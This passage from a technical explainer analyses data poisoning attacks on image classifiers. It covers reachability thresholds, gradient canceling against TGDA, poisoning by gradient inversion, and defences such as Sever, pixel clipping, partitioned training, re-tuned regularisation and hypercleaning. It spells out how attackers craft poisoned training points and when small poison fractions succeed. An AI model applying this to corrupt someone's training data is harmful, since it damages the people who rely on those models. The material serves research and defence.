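\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle \;=\; \varepsilon \cdot \text{average over poisoned points of } \frac{t}{1+e^{t}} .
$$

The left side is the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the weights grow in proportion. It is positive for a model that is confidently wrong, since smaller weights would reduce its loss. The poisoned points must then push the weights to grow. Only correctly classified points do this, and their push t/(1 + eᵗ) is small near t = 0 and at large t.

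The push is greatest where its derivative is zero, which gives (t − 1)eᵗ = 1. The solution is t ≈ 1.28, and the push there is t − 1 ≈ 0.28. This number is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function, the inverse of ueᵘ. No poisoned point can push harder, so producing w requires

$$
\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\!\left( \frac{\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle}{W(1/e)},\; 0 \right).
$$

For example, an inner product of 0.028 requires an ε of about 10%, or roughly 4,200 poisoned points for 42,000 clean ones. At ε = 3%, the attacker can reach only targets whose inner product is at most 0.0084. Computing τ takes one pass over the clean data and no training. Exceeding τ is necessary to make the target reachable. It is also sufficient if features can take any value, but may not be if they are bounded.

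With c classes, W((c − 1)/e) replaces W(1/e), which makes the threshold about four times lower for ten classes. With more than two classes, crossing the threshold is still necessary but no longer guarantees success. The same necessary condition applies to neural networks, because their last layer is a linear classifier on learned features.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* nevertheless reports the two-class value in its ten-class experiments, because that value predicted the results better. It is a rule of thumb, not a proven bound. The paper lists a threshold of 233% for the logistic regression weights that TGDA produced at ε = 100%. The ten-class formula gives about 59%, which is consistent with TGDA having reached those weights. Some of the discrepancy could also come from training that stopped before the gradient reached zero.

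### The threshold limits a target, not the damage

Halving a linear classifier's weights leaves its predictions unchanged but makes it less confident, which lowers the threshold. In the 2023 paper's example with three training points, a target with twice the trained weights needs ε of about 67%, even though the trained weights make the same predictions and need no poisoned points.

For logistic regression on MNIST, halving the target weights reduced the listed threshold from 115% to 54%. It also raised the accuracy drop at ε = 3% from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

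Shrinking a bad model's weights towards zero also moves its threshold towards zero. If features can take any value, an attacker with any ε can therefore use poisoned points with very large features to reach a logistic regression model that misclassifies every clean example.

A one-weight example shows why the size of the features matters. Suppose z = 1 for every clean example, so a negative weight misclassifies them all. At a weight just below zero, each clean point has a gradient of about −1/2, and a poisoned point at z = −R has a gradient of about R/2. The poisoned points can cancel the clean gradient only if εR exceeds 1, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. If features lie between −1 and 1, the attacker needs more poisoned points than clean ones. If R = 100, the attacker needs slightly more than 1% as many poisoned points as clean ones.

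The barrier in this example comes from the range of data the developer permits. A statement about the worst possible attack therefore means little unless the range of inputs the training pipeline accepts is specified.

### Gradient canceling

Gradient canceling is an attack that follows directly from the reachability condition. It keeps the target weights fixed and moves the poisoned points to minimise

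$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu) \big\|^2 .
$$

Mehra and Hamm's penalty method includes the same squared gradient as gradient canceling, but also updates the weights. Gradient canceling keeps the weights fixed, so its update for each poisoned point is the mixed derivative multiplied by the remaining uncancelled gradient. TGDA multiplies the same mixed derivative by v, the solution of the linear system. Gradient canceling therefore doesn't require a total gradient, a linear solve or training inside its loop.

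The targets come from GradPC, the method that overwrites trained weights directly. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points. TinyImageNet is a larger collection of small photographs.

| Data and model | Target weights | Canceling, ε = 3% | Canceling, 10% | Canceling, 100% | TGDA, 3% | TGDA, 10% | TGDA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
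| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 5.49 |
| MNIST, CNN | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |

At ε = 3%, gradient canceling did 2.5 to 8.6 times as much damage as TGDA, so TGDA's small drops were not close to the most damage an attack can do at that ε. At ε = 100%, the ratio was lower on every model, ranging from 7.5 for logistic regression to 1.1 for ResNet-18.

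The same table shows the barrier. When ε was 3%, which is below even the lower, proven threshold for every target, gradient canceling achieved only 30% to 63% of the target's damage. When ε was raised to the listed two-class threshold, between 98% and 248%, it achieved 92% to 98%. An unreachable target can therefore still be dangerous, because partly cancelling the gradient moves the trained model part of the way towards it.

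Replacing clean data with poisoned data, instead of only adding poisoned data, hardly changed the result. When the attacker removed random clean images to make room for the poisoned ones, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 3% fell by at most 0.25 points more. An attacker who chose which images to remove might gain more.

Some of gradient canceling's lead comes from extreme pixel values. Clipping its images to the range of the clean data reduced the accuracy drops on the three MNIST models to 11.28, 3.25 and 5.87 points, which are still two to five times TGDA's. But TGDA with the KFAC solver lowered a similar MNIST network's accuracy by 3.99 points, compared with 3.25 for clipped gradient canceling. The two experiments may not have limited pixel values in the same way, so this isn't a strict ranking, but it suggests that better curvature estimates can recover much of the effectiveness TGDA lost on that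 network.

Gradient matching also does not use a total gradient. It fixes the model at its clean weights and aligns the poisoned points' gradient with one that would make the model worse. At ε = 3% it slightly outperformed TGDA on all five models, with drops of 2.01 to 6.01 points. Computing how the weights respond therefore does not guarantee a stronger attack if the computation is inaccurate or the search gets stuck.

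### What fixing a target gives up

TGDA searches for any weights that raise the validation loss, whereas gradient canceling requires the attacker to choose target weights first. The best target depends on ε, because a more damaged model does more harm if training reaches it but usually has a higher threshold. Finding a good compromise means trying several targets, and the result for halved weights shows how much a poor choice can weaken the attack.

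*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* also reports an experiment in which gradient canceling targeted the weights that TGDA had produced at ε = 100%, but used fewer poisoned points. At ε = 3%, accuracy on the three MNIST models fell by 2.66, 1.39 and 0.98 points, slightly less than with TGDA itself at 3%. Gradient canceling's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from GradPC's targets rather than from a better way of moving the poisoned points.

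Below the threshold, gradient canceling reduces the leftover gradient at a target that training will not reach, and the set of points with the smallest leftover gradient need not produce the worst model. TGDA's objective is the validation loss itself, so it still measures damage at any ε. A tester could start TGDA from the points that gradient canceling found, though neither paper tries this.

### Imitating malicious gradients with data

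In distributed training, several machines compute gradients and send them to a server. A malicious machine can send any vector, which is enough to ruin the model. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked whether valid training images could also ruin the model by producing gradients similar to malicious ones.

On CIFAR-10, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and poisoned images making up 1% of each batch, the strongest attack made three of four training runs of a convolutional network diverge, leaving accuracy near random guessing. The poisoned images had ordinary pixel values. Requiring them to stay close to real images weakened the attack, and early stopping limited the damage.

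The Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients, prevented the collapse. With 20% poisoned images, the best validation accuracy still fell from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, and training took 17 to 34 epochs to reach its best accuracy instead of four. Vision transformers trained in a similar way were also vulnerable, but less so and at higher poisoning levels. Multi-Krum, a rule that averages only gradients close to one another, improved robustness overall but did not stop every attack.

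This attacker is much stronger than TGDA's. It sees the current weights and adds new poisoned images at every training step, whereas TGDA must fix its poisoned set before the final training run. Bouaziz and colleagues describe the setting as impractical for now. The result is consistent with the reachability threshold, which concerns weights at which training can settle, because a diverging run never settles. But it shows that restricting pixels to ordinary values cannot by itself rule out a collapse if the attacker can respond during training.

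### How much filtering recovers

Lu and colleagues tested four defences against TGDA on MNIST. Three of them remove 3% of the training points and retrain the model:

- The loss filter removes the points with the highest training loss.
- The influence filter removes the points with the largest estimated effect on the model, which it calculates from gradients and Hessian-vector products.
- Sever computes each point's gradient, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the points that stand out along it.

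MaxUp keeps all the data. It makes randomly perturbed copies of the training images and minimises the loss on the copies where it is highest. The table gives the accuracy drop, in percentage points, that remains at ε = 3%, with gradient canceling for comparison. LR means logistic regression, and a dash marks an unreported combination.

| Defence | TGDA, LR | TGDA, network | TGDA, CNN | Canceling, LR | Canceling, network | Canceling, CNN |
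|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 22.79 | 6.10 | 9.55 |
| Loss filter | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 | – | – | – |
| Influence filter | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 21.99 | 5.59 | 8.57 |
| MaxUp | 2.77 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 22.59 | 6.08 | 9.39 |
| Sever | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.98 | 12.81 | 3.22 | 5.55 |
| Pixel clipping | – | – | – | 11.28 | 3.25 | 5.87 |
| Clipping and Sever | – | – | – | 9.66 | 2.26 | 4.36 |

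The 2023 paper gives the undefended drop for gradient canceling on logistic regression as 22.79 here and 22.97 in its main comparison.

Sever helped most on every model, but it removed only 24% of TGDA's damage on logistic regression and 12% on the two networks. The 3% quota is large enough to cover every poisoned point, so a filter that found them all would have removed nearly all the damage. The results do not include models trained on clean data with each filter, so part of the remaining drop could come from discarding useful clean examples.

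The loss filter flags points that the model fits badly. TGDA's points keep their correct labels, so a trained model may fit them well, while unusual clean digits can have a high loss. Like TGDA, the influence filter depends on an inverse Hessian, so a poor linear solve can weaken the defence as well as the attack. Neither paper tests whether KFAC would improve the influence filter.

The cancellation condition helps to explain why Sever works better when ε is small. At the weights where training settles, the poisoned points' average gradient must be 1/ε times as long as the clean average and point the opposite way. At ε = 3%, it is about 33 times as long. At 100%, the two are equally long, so the poisoned points stand out less. Sever's results against gradient canceling on logistic regression fit this pattern: it recovered 44% of the lost accuracy at ε = 3%, 6% at 10% and 3% at 100%.

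Clipping pixels to the clean range removed 39% to 51% of gradient canceling's damage without identifying any poisoned points. Ordinary image files impose such a limit automatically, but developers whose data consists of arbitrary numerical features need to set one themselves.

### Partitioning the training data

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned point can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it. If the winning class leads by enough votes, a limited number of added points provably cannot change the prediction.

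DPA's guarantee comes with lower accuracy on clean data. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* tested DPA with 1,200 parts against gradient canceling at ε = 0.8%. DPA reduced the CNN's accuracy drop from 2.77 to 1.66 points, but splitting the data lowered its clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%. If the smaller drop is measured from the defended model's clean accuracy, the attacked CNN scores about 93.9% with DPA and 96.4% without it. On the same assumption, the three-layer network is also more accurate under attack without DPA, while DPA raises logistic regression's accuracy under attack from 84.1% to about 86.7%.

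DPA can still be worth using where a guarantee matters more than average accuracy. With 1,200 parts, it certified the predictions for 46% to 47% of test images, depending on the model. Empirical filters offer no such guarantee, because their measured results may not hold against a stronger attack.

### Regularisation tuned on trusted data

An L2 penalty adds (ρ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, which favours smaller weights. Like damping, it adds ρ to every curvature of the Hessian, but it changes how training responds and not just the calculation. In the example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a penalty of ρ = 0.1 reduces the true slope of the validation loss from 10.1 to 5.10. Damping of 0.1 also gave 5.10, but this was an error because the true slope was still 10.1.

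For logistic regression, the penalty also raises the reachability threshold of a target whose inner product is already positive, because it increases that inner product by at least ρ‖w‖². With ρ = 0.001 and ‖w‖² = 10, the required ε rises by about 3.6 percentage points.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this defence with 512 training examples, 171 trusted validation examples and up to 85 poisoned points. The tasks were to distinguish between two digits, between two kinds of clothing, and between dogs and fish. They compared fixed penalties with one that the defender re-tuned on the trusted data as the attack changed.

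Logistic regression was very vulnerable with a tiny penalty or one chosen by cross-validation on clean data. A very large penalty made it stable but caused underfitting, so its error was high even without an attack. Re-tuning the penalty gave the best compromise, since error without an attack was as low as with the penalty chosen on clean data and rose only moderately under attack. The re-tuned penalty grew with the number of poisoned points.

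A network with 266,433 weights behaved similarly. With a tiny penalty, its error reached 12% when the attacker added 85 points. When each layer had its own re-tuned penalty, the error rose moderately and levelled off at a poisoning fraction of about 10%. The penalties for the second and output layers grew fastest, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues interpret as a sign that those layers are more vulnerable.

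These results affect how to interpret TGDA's figures, because Lu and colleagues retrain the poisoned model with the same settings as the clean one. A developer who re-tunes the model on trusted data might lose less accuracy. However, the datasets behind these results were tiny, and training on more data already makes a model more stable, so the gain from re-tuning could be smaller on full MNIST or CIFAR-10.

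### When the attacker guesses the architecture

An attacker who does not know the model has to optimise against a substitute. Lu and colleagues measured how well TGDA's poisoned points transfer between the three MNIST models. In the table, rows show the model the attack used and columns show the model trained on the resulting points. The entries are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Optimised against | Logistic regression | Network | CNN |
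|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| CNN | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poisoning points made for logistic regression had little effect on the neural networks, and points made for the three-layer network had little effect on logistic regression. Points made for the CNN worked on all three models, and did about as much damage to the other two as points made for those models, or more. An attacker who didn't know which of the three was the target could therefore have made points for the CNN and lost very little effectiveness.

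Keeping an architecture secret is therefore weak protection, at least on this dataset. The attacker in these tests still had the clean training data, so the tests don't cover an attacker who must guess that too. The table gives a team testing its own model a reason to generate points against several architectures and report the largest drop, because an attack optimised only against the deployed model can miss a stronger one.

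### The same derivative as a defence

A developer with some trusted validation data can use implicit differentiation to reduce the validation loss instead of raising it. In data hypercleaning, each training example has an adjustable weight sₙ between 0 and 1, and the training loss is the sum of sₙℓₙ. The mixed derivative for sₙ is simply the gradient of example n, so the total gradient formula becomes

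$$
\frac{d\ell}{ds_n} = -\,\nabla_w \ell_n \cdot v ,
\qquad (\nabla_{ww} f)\, v = \nabla_w \ell .
$$

One linear solve gives v, and one dot product per example then shows whether giving that example more weight would lower or raise the validation loss. The developer reduces the weight of the examples that would raise it and continues training.

In the averaging model with a poisoned value of 5, the trained weight is 0.5 and v is 0.05. The poisoned value's gradient is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, so the derivative of the validation loss with respect to that value's weight is 0.225. Counting the value less therefore reduces the loss. For a clean value of −1, the derivative is −0.075, so that value should keep its full weight. If the poisoned value's weight falls to zero, the trained weight returns to 0 and the attack has no effect.

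Tuning the L2 penalty has the same structure. The attacker and the defender differentiate the same validation loss, so both can use the same v. The attacker multiplies v by the mixed derivative for the poisoned points and ascends the resulting gradient, while the defender multiplies v by the mixed derivative for the penalty and descends. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues derive both gradients this way, but estimate them by unrolling in their experiments.

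A better solver helps both attackers and defenders. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, KFAC strengthened TGDA and also improved hypercleaning on ResNet-18 and BERT. The hypercleaning tests used random label errors, however, so they do not show that the method would find TGDA's crafted points, which have correct labels. Hypercleaning can also overfit a small validation set, because it has one adjustable weight per training example.

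*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng et al., 2021) uses implicit differentiation to remove backdoors. The inner problem searches for one small change that makes the model misclassify many clean images when added to them, as a stand-in for the attacker's unknown trigger. The outer problem adjusts the model's weights so that even the worst such change does little harm. The total gradient includes an indirect term for how that change shifts as the weights move. Because both problems share one loss, this term vanishes if the inner search is exact, but it matters in practice because the search stops early.
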